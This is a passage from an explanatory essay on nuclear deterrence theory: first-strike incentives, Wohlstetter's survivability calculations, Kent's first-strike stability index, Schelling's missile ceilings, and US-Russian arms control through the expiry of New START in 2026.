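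Adding up the probabilities gives the same fraction. Only one country can strike first, so if three countries agree on how likely each is to do so, those chances add up to at most 1. The three therefore cannot all see more than a two-thirds chance that one of the others will strike first. If striking makes sense only above that level, at least one country has no reason to strike, and once the others take that into account, they have none either. The threshold of 0.56 in the example is too low to guarantee this among three powers.

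A first-strike advantage can still lead to war when a concession would not stop the attack, or when a government considers conceding no better than war. A president who hears that missiles are already in flight, for example, has nothing useful to concede. Powell's result also depends on what the players know. O'Neill's survey *International Relations Applications of Game Theory* (1990) notes that Powell's escalation game assumes complete information, meaning that each side knows the other's preferences.

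### How small doubts spread

Game theorists use the name Stag Hunt for a situation in which neither side wants to attack a peaceful rival, and each would attack only if it expected the other to. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if both keep to the plan, although either can catch a hare alone. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve this problem by talking. O'Neill recalls that most game theorists had either never heard of the game or thought it trivial, because one outcome is best for both players.

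The economists Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, showed that it is not trivial if the two sides have even slightly different information. In their model, two armed groups decide in each period whether to attack or stay peaceful. Four values matter to each side:

- V is the value of lasting peace.
- F is the value of attacking a peaceful rival.
- W is the value of a war in which both attack at once.
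- S is the value of suffering a surprise attack.

F is greater than W, and W is greater than S, so moving first always brings some advantage. An attack by both sides is therefore always a possible equilibrium. If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, peace is also a possible equilibrium as long as V is at least as great as F. How bad it would be to be surprised doesn't affect this condition, because in a peaceful equilibrium neither side expects a surprise attack.

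Chassang and Padro i Miquel then let the value of peace vary from period to period, and assume there is always some chance, however small, that peace has become worthless. Each side receives its own very accurate estimate of that value but cannot see its rival's.

Suppose F is 0.6, W is 0 and S is −0.6. A government that estimates the value of peace at less than 0.6 will attack even a peaceful rival. One with an estimate of 0.61 would prefer peace, but if it sees an even chance that its rival's estimate is below 0.6, attacking is worth 0.30 and staying peaceful is worth almost nothing, so it attacks. A government with an estimate of 0.62 must then allow for an attack by a rival at 0.61, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates. It stops at 1.2, where peace is valuable enough to justify an even chance of being surprised.

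If peace is actually worth about 1, both sides therefore attack. Both know that peace is worth far more than a successful surprise attack, and making their estimates more accurate does not save them. Peace survives these small doubts only if

**V − F > W − S.**

What a side would lose by attacking a peaceful rival must be greater than what it would gain by attacking an aggressive one.

With Schelling's payoffs (V = 1, F = h, W = 0 and S = −h), the condition becomes h < 0.5. Schelling's limit was P < 1 − h, so he would expect peace for almost any h below 1 if mistaken attacks were very unlikely. The two conditions agree when P is 0.5, which is the probability that a government at the tipping point assigns to an attack by its rival.

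Both models produce a sudden change from peace to war, but suspicion plays a different role in each. In Schelling's model, the extra layers of "he thinks I think" had no effect below the limit, but when each side has private information, they can cause war by themselves. A high value of h is therefore dangerous even between governments that almost never make mistakes. However, the private-information model leaves out bargaining and its players cannot back down, so it probably overstates how easily governments would be trapped.

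Better information may not solve the problem in a long rivalry either. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) finds that in a repeated game, conflict between states that only want security can remain fairly likely even as the chance of misreading any single action approaches zero. A government may not know that its rival has misread something it did, so the two sides can come to hold different beliefs about who started the trouble. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compared their results with an earlier one-shot model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which wars between such states were likely to be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improved.

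### When more weapons make peace less secure

Chassang and Padro i Miquel assume that adding weapons to both sides makes every kind of war worse. When both know the value of peace, this can only help, because a surprise attack becomes less attractive. When they have small private doubts, it also matters how much worse it becomes to be caught by surprise. Suppose peace is worth 1 and both sides add weapons in two steps:

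| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | V − F | W − S | Does peace survive small doubts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes |
| More | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No |
| Enough to ruin both | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 | Yes |

The first increase makes attacking a peaceful rival less rewarding, but it hurts the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker, so each side has more reason to fear waiting. After the second increase, both sides face ruin whoever attacks first, so they have little reason to hurry.

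Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this is why nuclear weapons may have kept the superpowers at peace while automatic rifles fuel civil wars in Africa. But their conclusion about nuclear weapons depends on very large arsenals shrinking the gap between W and S to its minimum, which means that a first strike cannot disarm the victim. If it could, the gap would widen again, and large nuclear arsenals could have the effect shown in the middle row of the table.

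They also found that unequal strength can make peace easier. The stronger side has little to fear from a first attack, and the weaker side gains little by attacking an overwhelming opponent first. But the weaker side still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive, or the stronger side will attack out of greed.

### Does game theory recommend attacking?

The economist Alexander Field thinks that theorists of deterrence rely on the prestige of game theory without accepting its conclusions. In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, Field (2014) argues that nuclear rivals face a prisoner's dilemma if they are rational, care only about themselves and have some chance of destroying the enemy's forces or its will to retaliate. Each should then attack at once, whatever it expects the other to do. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, drew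 this conclusion about the Soviet Union.

Field argues that changing the military balance does not help, because advocates of attack can adapt their argument to any balance. They can say that a strong country should strike to finish off its rival, or that a weak one should strike before it loses its weapons. Yet neither superpower attacked during four decades in which the balance shifted considerably. Field concludes that deterrence works because people are not the selfish calculators that standard theory assumes, and that researchers have to study it using evidence of how people behave, including laboratory experiments.

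But "some chance" of disarming the enemy creates a prisoner's dilemma only if it makes attacking a peaceful rival better than peace. Suppose peace is worth 1, a victory without retaliation 1.5, and an attack that provokes retaliation −20. Attacking beats peace only if the chance of avoiding retaliation is above about 98 per cent. At lower odds the two sides are in a Stag Hunt, and selfish, rational players can keep the peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model the security dilemma this way, with peace between two normal states as one equilibrium and conflict as another.

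Field has a stronger point about the will to retaliate. A government whose country is already in ruins may gain nothing by destroying another. If its rival is sure it would reason this way, the threat of retaliation is worthless. In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) agree that classical deterrence theory is flawed in both logic and evidence, but they try to repair it with other game-theoretic models in which the credibility of threats is central.

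However, an attacker does not have to be sure of retaliation to be deterred. In the example above, a 3 per cent chance is enough. This partly supports Field, since that chance may come from anger, a standing order or an officer who fires without thinking about what it would achieve. But even a perfectly selfish and rational attacker would have to consider the chance of retaliation, as long as the victim had weapons left to fire.

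## Wohlstetter and the calculation of what survives an attack

Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* is about how much a country could still fire after being attacked. In 1958 most commentators thought this hardly mattered. They reasoned that neither superpower would start a war, because both had hydrogen bombs and each could ruin the other. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared them to two scorpions in a bottle. Wohlstetter wrote that Winston Churchill, Henry Kissinger and the leaders of both American parties believed in this automatic balance.

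The belief went back to October 1945, when Eugene Rabinowitch and two fellow physicists wrote in *Life* magazine that two countries able to wipe out each other's cities would be in roughly equal positions, even if one had three times as many bombs. Wohlstetter discussed their article in a 1968 letter included in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009). He thought that because of Hiroshima, people saw the bomb as a weapon against cities and so overlooked that it could also destroy an enemy's bombs.

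### Why matching the rival's weapons is not enough

A single outdated atomic bomb, dropped from an obsolete plane, might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. Wohlstetter therefore thought that building as many weapons as the Soviet Union did not ensure that enough would survive an attack to strike back. Zarate and Sokolski also print his notes from around 1960 on Senator John F. Kennedy's speeches about a "missile gap", which make the same point. He wrote that a victim could have more weapons than its attacker before an attack and little or nothing to strike back with afterwards.

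The journalist Richard Rovere thought only a madman would attack the United States, even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that even with the ten bombers at ten separate places, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

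He did not show his working, but the figure is plausible. The attacker could aim 1,000 missiles at each shelter. If each had only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying the shelter, the chance of all 1,000 failing would be about one in a million.

Many of the optimists also assumed that the Soviets would attack in a way that suited the West. They pictured Soviet bombers flying in a mass over the Arctic and through the American radar line, perhaps after days of visible troop movements. Wohlstetter called these "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies" and thought no sensible Soviet planner would choose them.

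### The six hurdles

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliating force must clear to deter an attack, and surviving the attack is only one of them.

1. It must be safe and affordable in peacetime. Spreading bombers over more bases gives the enemy more targets, but a squadron and its tankers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy an unprotected squadron cost perhaps 16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the ratio at about ten to one in the attacker's favour. Other kinds of protection, such as moving missiles around by road, made accidents more likely.
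2. It must survive the attack. Bombers waiting on alert deep inside the United States could probably escape an attack by other bombers. They would do much worse against long-range missiles, and worse still against missiles fired from submarines near the coast.
3. Leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order through. Submarines and airborne bombers were good at surviving but hard to reach, because an enemy could jam their radio links or destroy the communication centres.
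4. The weapons must have enough fuel to reach their targets. Most American bombers could not attack the Soviet Union and return without some use of overseas bases.
5. They must get past fighters and missile defences. New missiles such as Minuteman and Polaris were small, which made them easier to hide or protect but left little room for decoys.
6. They must destroy the target even if people have taken shelter. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000. With strong blast shelters the attacker would need about 60, and with deep rock shelters perhaps more than a thousand.

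The fractions of the force that clear each hurdle multiply. Suppose half the force survives the attack, 70 per cent of the survivors receive the order, 80 per cent of those reach enemy territory and 60 per cent of those get through the defences. Then only 17 per cent of the original force gets through. Small missiles and hidden submarines did well at one hurdle and badly at another, so Wohlstetter distrusted every claim that a new weapon had solved the problem.

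Command was the hurdle that most worried Wohlstetter and his RAND colleague Henry Rowen. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) breaks it into steps: someone has to establish that an attack is under way, identify the attacker, tell the surviving leaders, and get their decision to the forces. If that decision never leaves the capital, no missiles are launched, however many survived the attack. Because there is only one president, command is also harder to duplicate than missiles. Wohlstetter and Rowen calculated that keeping one substitute president in the air at all times would take about ten substitutes, each flying 73 hours a month.

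A government could avoid this weakness by telling its forces to fire if they lost contact. Wohlstetter and Rowen rejected that because a broken radio link could then start a war. They wanted commanders to fire only on a positive order, which made it more important to protect the people and equipment that would send it.

The air force had recently adopted a similar rule for bombers, known as "fail-safe". Crews took off on a serious but uncertain warning and turned back unless they received an order to continue. If crews instead continued unless recalled, a false alarm and a faulty radio could lead a lone bomber to start a war, which Wohlstetter thought would be perhaps the worst way for one to begin.

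### The case against missiles in Europe

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States offered its allies two missiles, Thor and Jupiter, that could reach Soviet territory from Europe. Wohlstetter accepted that Washington had to reassure its allies quickly, but he thought officials had chosen these missiles because they seemed to match the Soviet ones, without asking how many would survive an attack.

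The missiles' bases were so close to the Soviet Union that Soviet forces could hit them with roughly 50 to 100 times the explosive power they could deliver to the United States, with more than twice the accuracy and very little warning. The missiles used liquid oxygen, which crews could not keep in the tanks for long, so launching them would take longer than getting a bomber on alert off the ground. According to press reports, the planned sites would not have blast shelters.

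The decision to fire would also take longer. A bomber can take off and come back, but nobody can reliably recall a missile, so leaders would want much clearer evidence before launching. If an ally shared control, two governments would have to agree on what the evidence meant.

Yet the same missiles would be useful in a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders might reasonably wonder why their enemy had bought weapons that could strike first but could not retaliate. Wohlstetter warned that such a force would "tend to provoke rather than to deter general war".

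### A simple exchange

The arithmetic of survival is short enough to do by hand. Suppose a country has 200 missiles in silos and an attacker aims the same number of warheads, r, at each. If every warhead has a chance p of destroying its silo, and each succeeds or fails independently, a silo survives with probability

(1 − p)ʳ.

*Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, by the Los Alamos physicist Canavan (1997), uses the same rule in a more elaborate model of missile exchanges. Multiplying by 200 gives the average number of survivors.

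| Chance that a warhead destroys its silo | One warhead per silo | Two per silo | Three per silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80 | 32 | 12.8 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

With two warheads per silo, raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the expected number of surviving silos from eight to 0.5. If warheads scatter around the target in a normal distribution, reducing the typical miss distance by only 27 per cent is enough to raise p by that much.

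Accuracy matters more than explosive yield against hardened targets. Glenn Kent, an air force general who later worked at RAND, gave the usual measure of a warhead's power against such targets in a memoir that RAND published in 2008. The measure is the yield raised to the power of two thirds, divided by the square of the typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore increases the measure as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

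If an average of half a silo survives, about 61 per cent of attacks would destroy every silo and the other 39 per cent would leave at least one, so even an attacker with excellent weapons has a large chance of failing to destroy them all. At p = 0.8, the chance of destroying every silo is only about one in 3,500.

These results depend on several assumptions, and small changes in them can matter more than the quality of the warheads:

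- Failures are independent. Suppose that the 5 per cent of warheads that fail do so because their missile never leaves the ground, and that both warheads for a silo ride on the same missile. Ten silos then survive on average, instead of half of one.
- The attacker knows how well its weapons work. If there is a 10 per cent chance that p is really 0.5, the average number of survivors rises from 0.5 to about 5.5.
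- The attacker knows where every target is. If the 200 missiles are on mobile launchers and the attacker can find only 90 per cent of them, at least 20 survive however accurate its warheads are. This is why better tracking of launchers and submarines, perhaps with AI, could matter more than another gain in accuracy.
- The missiles are still there when the warheads arrive. A victim that launches on warning leaves the attacker with empty silos, at the price of trusting its sensors.

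The number of missiles an attacker must use also depends on how many warheads each one carries. Delivering 400 warheads takes 400 missiles if each carries one, but only 40 if each carries ten.

RAND's calculations in the 1950s were much more detailed but depended on the same kinds of inputs. Wohlstetter and Rowen forecast that in 1962 the Soviet missile force might destroy more than 97 per cent of America's bombers on ground alert and more than 90 per cent of its missiles. They proposed spending an extra $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year, mainly on shelters and protected communications, and estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the force would then survive.

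The forecast of near-total loss relied on intelligence estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, and the Soviets built far fewer. This does not undermine the case for shelters, because American planners could not have been sure in 1959 that the estimates were too high. But a government that calculates correctly from wrong estimates can still badly misjudge how much danger it is in.

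### Comparing the cost of going first with the cost of going second

Counting what survives an attack does not by itself show whether a leader would want to launch one. Kent objected to the usual test of deterrence because it compared a Soviet attack with peace, and almost any nuclear war looks worse than peace. He thought that leaders in a crisis would compare striking first with waiting and perhaps being struck. In his RAND memoir, he explains how he came to the problem.

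Kent began the work with Randall DeValk and David Thaler, and he and Thaler turned it into a numerical index in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). They assumed that the attacker would first strike the targets where each warhead would achieve the most, such as submarines in port and bombers on the ground, and then silos. They then calculated how many weapons each side would have left and how much damage those could do. Each extra weapon would do less damage than the last, because the most valuable targets would be hit first. By their estimate, 2,000 weapons could destroy 80 per cent of what the United States valued but only 55 per cent of what the Soviet Union did, since American people and industry were more concentrated.

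Next they gave each outcome a cost:

**C = D(self) + 0.3 × [1 − D(other)]**

D is the share of a country's population, industry and other assets that the war destroys. A government cares most about damage to itself, but it also counts whatever it fails to destroy on the other side as a loss, with 0.3 times the weight. Kent chose the 0.3 himself and allowed for other values.

If C₁ is the cost of going first and C₂ the cost of going second, the index is

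**(C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union).**

It runs from 0, when one side can strike without loss, to 1, when neither side gains by going first. The table gives two invented cases in which the rivals are identical.

| Forces | Order | Damage suffered | Damage inflicted | Cost | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | First | 40% | 80% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| | Second | 80% | 40% | 0.98 | |
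| Protected | First | 75% | 80% | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| | Second | 80% | 75% | 0.88 | |

If peace involves no loss, striking first has the lower expected loss once the chance of a rival's attack exceeds C₁/C₂, because a leader who waits loses C₂ only if the attack comes. This threshold is 47 per cent with vulnerable forces and 93 per cent with protected ones. It is close to what Powell called the threshold of inevitability, and it connects force calculations with the models of fear.

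Multiplying the two ratios hides some of this. An index of 0.22 could mean that both sides would strike at 47 per cent, or that one would strike at 25 per cent and the other only at 88. Canavan notes that analysts could use the ratio of the two costs as the index, the difference between them, or the cost of going second alone. The ratio and the difference usually agree, but the cost of going second, which some Russian analysts preferred, often gives a very different answer.

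Some results surprised people who worked on arms control. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found no undue instability between the American and Soviet forces of the time, and warned that merely cutting the number of weapons might reduce stability. For instance, a treaty that cut each side's submarines without requiring more of the rest to stay at sea could remove the weapons most likely to survive an attack. Kent also concluded that some cheating could help, because an enemy cannot target secret missiles, but he and his colleagues decided not to emphasise that finding.

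The index also improves when both sides put bombers on alert and send submarines to sea, although many people regard an alert as a step towards war. Kent treated "first-strike stability" as the part of crisis stability that depends on the number, type and readiness of weapons. The index therefore includes the protection that an alert provides but not the possibility that a frightened rival will see it as preparation to attack.

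Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, extended the method to nationwide missile defences and found that these generally made striking first more attractive. Even a defence too weak to stop a full attack might stop retaliation by the few missiles that survived a first strike.

### How many surviving weapons deter?

Wohlstetter's critics could accept his arithmetic and still think he had answered the wrong question. The British physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate who had worked on military planning during the Second World War, argued in 1956 that if air power had abolished global war, the West should ask how little effort would keep it abolished. The diplomat George Kennan called the American concern with surprise attack obsessive. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1969 that any real political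 leader would see a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of his cities as a catastrophic blunder.

The exchange calculation gives them a good deal of support. An attacker with two superb warheads for every silo still has about a 39 per cent chance of leaving at least one missile intact, and no government has tested such an attack at the scale required. The attacker's leaders would be risking their own cities on a plan that had to work almost perfectly the first time.

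According to Shapley's *Promise and Power* (1993), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara privately decided during the Cuban missile crisis that a single Soviet warhead from Cuba hitting one American city was unacceptable.

Wohlstetter replied that bombs that survived an attack might still not reach their targets. A few missiles, fired late and without coordination, would face an alert defence and perhaps a population already in shelters. He also thought Blackett had been too confident about the facts. Blackett's book dismissed as unlikely a report that an American hydrogen bomb could fit on an intercontinental missile. The report was correct, and it undermined Blackett's calculations about attacks on bomber bases.

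Wohlstetter also did not believe that uncertainty would restrain the attacker as much as the optimists hoped. The attacker can study the defender's weaknesses for years before choosing when to strike. On 3 December 1941, four days before Japan attacked, the British commander in the Far East told reporters that Japan did not know which way to turn, and he found its uncertainty reassuring.

This second reply is weaker than the first. An attacker knows its own plans better than the defender does, but it may not know whether its missiles will work or whether the defender has already decided to launch on warning. Wohlstetter himself reported that the estimated cost of one missile had risen more than fiftyfold in eight years, and that early claims about missiles were nearly always too optimistic. There is no obvious reason to think Soviet planners were better at forecasting how their own missiles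 would perform.

Wohlstetter's most important argument was that an attacker weighs the risk of striking against the risk of not striking. He called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks". More than 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, and the country had recovered. A government facing defeat in a smaller war, or a revolt spreading through its satellites, might accept a loss that would be unthinkable in peacetime. It might accept an even larger one if it expected the United States to attack.

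Wohlstetter and Rowen calculated how likely an American attack would have to be for Soviet leaders to gain by striking first. Supporters of "minimum deterrence" proposed a force able to kill about ten million people, or a quarter of the population of the 135 largest Soviet cities. But Soviet leaders might compare those deaths with the 150 million they would expect if the United States struck first. If they wanted only to minimise expected deaths, and were sure that striking first would limit the loss to ten million, they should attack once the chance of an American strike exceeded one in fifteen. If retaliation would instead kill 100 million, the chance would have to exceed two in three.

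This is a strong reason to prefer a large protected force to a small one, but it does not show that a small one would fail. Few leaders would treat an attack on their country as a problem in minimising expected deaths, and they would usually have some way of backing down. McNamara's judgement fits Bundy's view, but in October 1962 he could still hope for a settlement and was not choosing between one destroyed city and fifty. The two sides were largely describing different situations. A handful of surviving bombs is probably enough to deter an attack while leaders believe they can avoid war, but Wohlstetter was worried about what they would do once they stopped believing it.

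The gap was also narrower than the rhetoric suggested. When Wohlstetter and Rowen considered whether the United States might be tempted to strike first, they thought the prospect of 40 or 50 million American dead would make its leaders very reluctant. So even by their standards, retaliation beyond a certain level would add little deterrence.

McNamara eventually set a requirement of this kind for American forces, which had to be able to survive a surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. This standard became known as assured destruction. A speaker interviewed by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, said McNamara adopted it because planning to destroy all Soviet weapons would have meant buying more forces without end. McNamara's estimate of how much destruction was enough included "an ample margin of safety". The standard was a budget rule as well as a theory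 of deterrence, so it is poor evidence of how little would have deterred Soviet leaders.

### What the calculations leave out

Force calculations assume that leaders know the results. Kent named stress, false information and misjudgement of the enemy's intentions as causes of instability that he did not think anyone could quantify. His RAND colleague Paul Davis was less pessimistic, and in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989) he tried to represent the leaders' reasoning as well as their weapons.

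Attacks on weapons are also much harder to separate from attacks on cities in practice than in a model. The Pentagon is a military target in the middle of greater Washington. The WGBH speaker mentioned studies in which planners choosing only military targets might put as many as 60 warheads on Moscow. A victim might see no difference between such a strike and one meant to destroy the city, and might retaliate accordingly.

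Most exchange models also stop after each side has fired once. Wohlstetter and Rowen thought a sensible attacker would keep weapons in reserve, and that the victim should spare some enemy cities so that it could use the threat of destroying them to end the war. Ending the war this way requires someone on the other side with the authority to stop fighting and a working line to reach them. An attack designed to destroy the enemy's command system could eliminate both.

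The models begin with two governments already considering nuclear war, and historians have questioned whether leaders in real crises ever came close to reasoning this way.

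## When crisis stability and arms-race stability pull apart

A government that doubts whether enough of its missiles would survive an attack can build more. That may discourage a first strike, but it also gives the rival a reason to build more. A treaty that caps missile numbers can slow this arms race, but it may also make a first strike easier.

### Why a low ceiling can be dangerous

In chapter 10 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined a treaty limiting both sides to the same number of missiles. He supposed that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to threaten adequate retaliation, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The table shows how many missiles an attacker must fire to leave the other side with about 100.

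| Victim's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire | Attacking missiles per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/2 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 3/4 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 7/8 | 2,400 | 3 |

An attacker that keeps to the treaty has just enough missiles under a ceiling of 200, but under a ceiling of 800, the victim would still have about 400 left after the attacker fired everything it had.

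A high ceiling also makes cheating less useful. Suppose one side secretly builds 100 extra missiles. Under a ceiling of 200, that side can fire 300 and leave the other with about 75 missiles, which is below the safe level. Under a ceiling of 800, it can fire 900 and the other side will still have about 375. Schelling added that if both sides had already built nearly as many missiles as they could afford, neither could pay for the lead it would need.

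Schelling cared more about whether a weapon rewards striking first than about how many civilians it would kill. By that standard, one of the safest weapons is a well-hidden, inaccurate missile carrying a bomb with heavy fallout. This reverses the usual case for disarmament, which assumes that fewer weapons make war less likely, especially if governments give up the ones that would kill the most civilians.

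An imperfect defence is more useful for protecting missiles than cities. A defence that would save half a missile force may leave enough weapons for retaliation to deter the attack, whereas an even chance of saving Chicago from a hydrogen bomb is little comfort to its residents.

Schelling did not think such a simple example made a strong case for arms races, and its result depends heavily on the assumptions. If ten surviving missiles were enough to deter, an attacker would have to fire about 880 missiles at a force of 200. A ceiling of 200 would then be safer than a ceiling of 400 is under the table's assumptions.

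The example also assumes that the attacker cannot see which missiles it has destroyed before firing again. If it could see this and fired again only at the survivors, it would need about 1,400 missiles to reduce a force of 800 to 100. However large the victim's force was, the attacker would never need more than two missiles for each of the victim's. This would work only if the victim did not fire its remaining missiles while the attacker checked its results.

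In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its violence if it comes, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. A high ceiling on missiles may serve the first aim but work against the other two, since a war fought with 800 missiles on each side could be far worse than one fought with 200. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) accepted that arms control might cost more money than it saved. He thought rivals should be willing to negotiate for more weapons, fewer weapons or different ones.

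### How different weapons affect each kind of stability

The same weapon can strengthen one kind of stability and weaken the other. The table shows the usual effects, though much depends on how a country deploys the weapon.

| Weapon or measure | Crisis stability | Arms-race stability |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | Usually improve it, because they can wait | Usually improve it, because the owner needs fewer spare missiles, although rivals may invest in hunting them |
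| Extra single-warhead missiles in silos | Can improve it, because the attacker has more targets to destroy | Weaken it, because the rival sees a larger force |
| Land missiles with several warheads | Weaken it, because each is both a powerful weapon and a valuable target | Weaken it, because a country can add warheads faster than its rival can add silos |
| Nationwide missile defence | Usually weakens it, because it may stop a retaliation already reduced by a first strike | Weakens it, because the rival can respond with more warheads |
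| Hardened silos | Improve it until the rival's missiles become accurate enough | Mostly improve it, because they threaten nobody, but they reward work on accuracy |

Crisis stability and arms-race stability conflict most clearly when two rival countries both add single-warhead missiles. Each country may be safer from a first strike, even though the arms race has sped up.

Missiles with several warheads are worse for crisis stability because they can let an attacker destroy more missiles than it uses. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker must use two missiles to destroy one, and with equal forces it runs out first. If every missile carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five others and the 50 warheads on them.

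Submarines can also be threatening if they come close enough to strike with little warning. Acton describes how two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast in August 1978. The United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them.

These judgements can go out of date. Schelling warned that a satellite launched to alert both sides to an attack might a year later help an attacker find its targets. Negotiators might also ban precise guidance because it favours a first strike, then discover that the mobile missiles they wanted for their survivability could not work without it.

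### What governments wrote into treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted part of this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences but allowed each country two sites, one to protect its capital and one to protect a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per country. In the preamble to the treaty, the two governments claimed a benefit for both kinds of stability, predicting that limits on defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons and lower the risk of nuclear war.

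An interim agreement signed on the same day was less consistent with the theory. It froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries could obey it while putting several warheads on missiles that had carried one. The agreement slowed competition in launchers but allowed the kind of expansion that most increased the reward for striking first.

The theory's clearest official expression is the US-Soviet joint statement of 1 June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The two governments agreed to seek strategic stability by removing incentives for a nuclear first strike, putting fewer warheads on each missile or bomber, and giving priority to weapons likely to survive an attack. They also promised to tell each other every year about planned changes in their forces, and to seek "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses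 and defenses".

Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. Article II, reproduced in NTI's *START II*, required the United States and Russia to eliminate or convert by 2003 every launcher for land-based intercontinental missiles with more than one warhead. Submarine missiles could still carry several warheads. A paper on the treaty in the Federation of American Scientists archive describes multiple-warhead land missiles as the most destabilising type of nuclear weapon and the American submarine force as "stabilizing".

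The distinction follows from the theory, because a submarine at sea is much harder to hit than a silo. It also suited the United States, which relied heavily on submarines, while many of the Soviet Union's warheads had been on large land-based missiles. We cannot tell from the treaty text which reason mattered more to American negotiators.

START II never took effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 1997 protocol moved the final deadline to the end of 2007, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the US Senate never ratified that change. The United States and Russia still called the ABM Treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability" in a joint statement printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1999). The Bush administration then withdrew from the treaty. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty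 II (1993)*, Russia abandoned START II on 14 June 2002. The American withdrawal had taken effect the day before.

Russia's stated reason fits the theory well. A country that expects to face missile defences has an incentive to keep missiles that each carry many warheads, even though those missiles are tempting targets. But the ban would also have required Russia to give up much of its existing land-based missile force, so the American decision may have given its leaders a convenient reason to abandon it.

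### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads but did not revive the ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a successor. After the six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

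President Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits. Daryl Kimball reports in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump turned down the offer and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that included China. No negotiations with Russia or China had begun by December.

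Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries', according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On 20 November, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026).

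A third power makes it harder to choose a ceiling. Suppose three countries have 400 missiles each, and each missile has an even chance of destroying its target, as in Schelling's example. If two of them attack the third together, they can fire 800 missiles and leave it with 100. With a ceiling of 200, they leave it with 50. A cautious government might therefore want as many missiles as its two rivals combined, but the three cannot all have that.

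The end of the treaty removed a legal limit, but that alone does not show that either country has exceeded it. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles. The pledge would help crisis stability because adding warheads to existing missiles is usually quicker than building new ones, and on land it would recreate the force that START II was meant to eliminate.

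The three governments might also hold back without a treaty. Schelling pointed out in 1960 that the nuclear powers had stopped testing for some time with no formal agreement, probably because each expected the others to resume if it did. This kind of restraint is easy to start, but without inspections a country may not be sure its rivals are keeping to it. Extra warheads inside a missile are especially hard to see.

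### What governments mean by "strategic stability"

In Shenzhen the three leaders committed themselves to "maintaining strategic stability" and did not define it. Acton reports three ways in which people use the phrase, as distinguished by Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the New START talks:

- the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces
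- the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states
- a regional or global environment in which states have peaceful and harmonious relations

A weapon can look stabilising under one meaning of stability and irrelevant or harmful under another. For example, a new missile submarine may reduce the temptation to strike first in a crisis but worsen relations between two countries.

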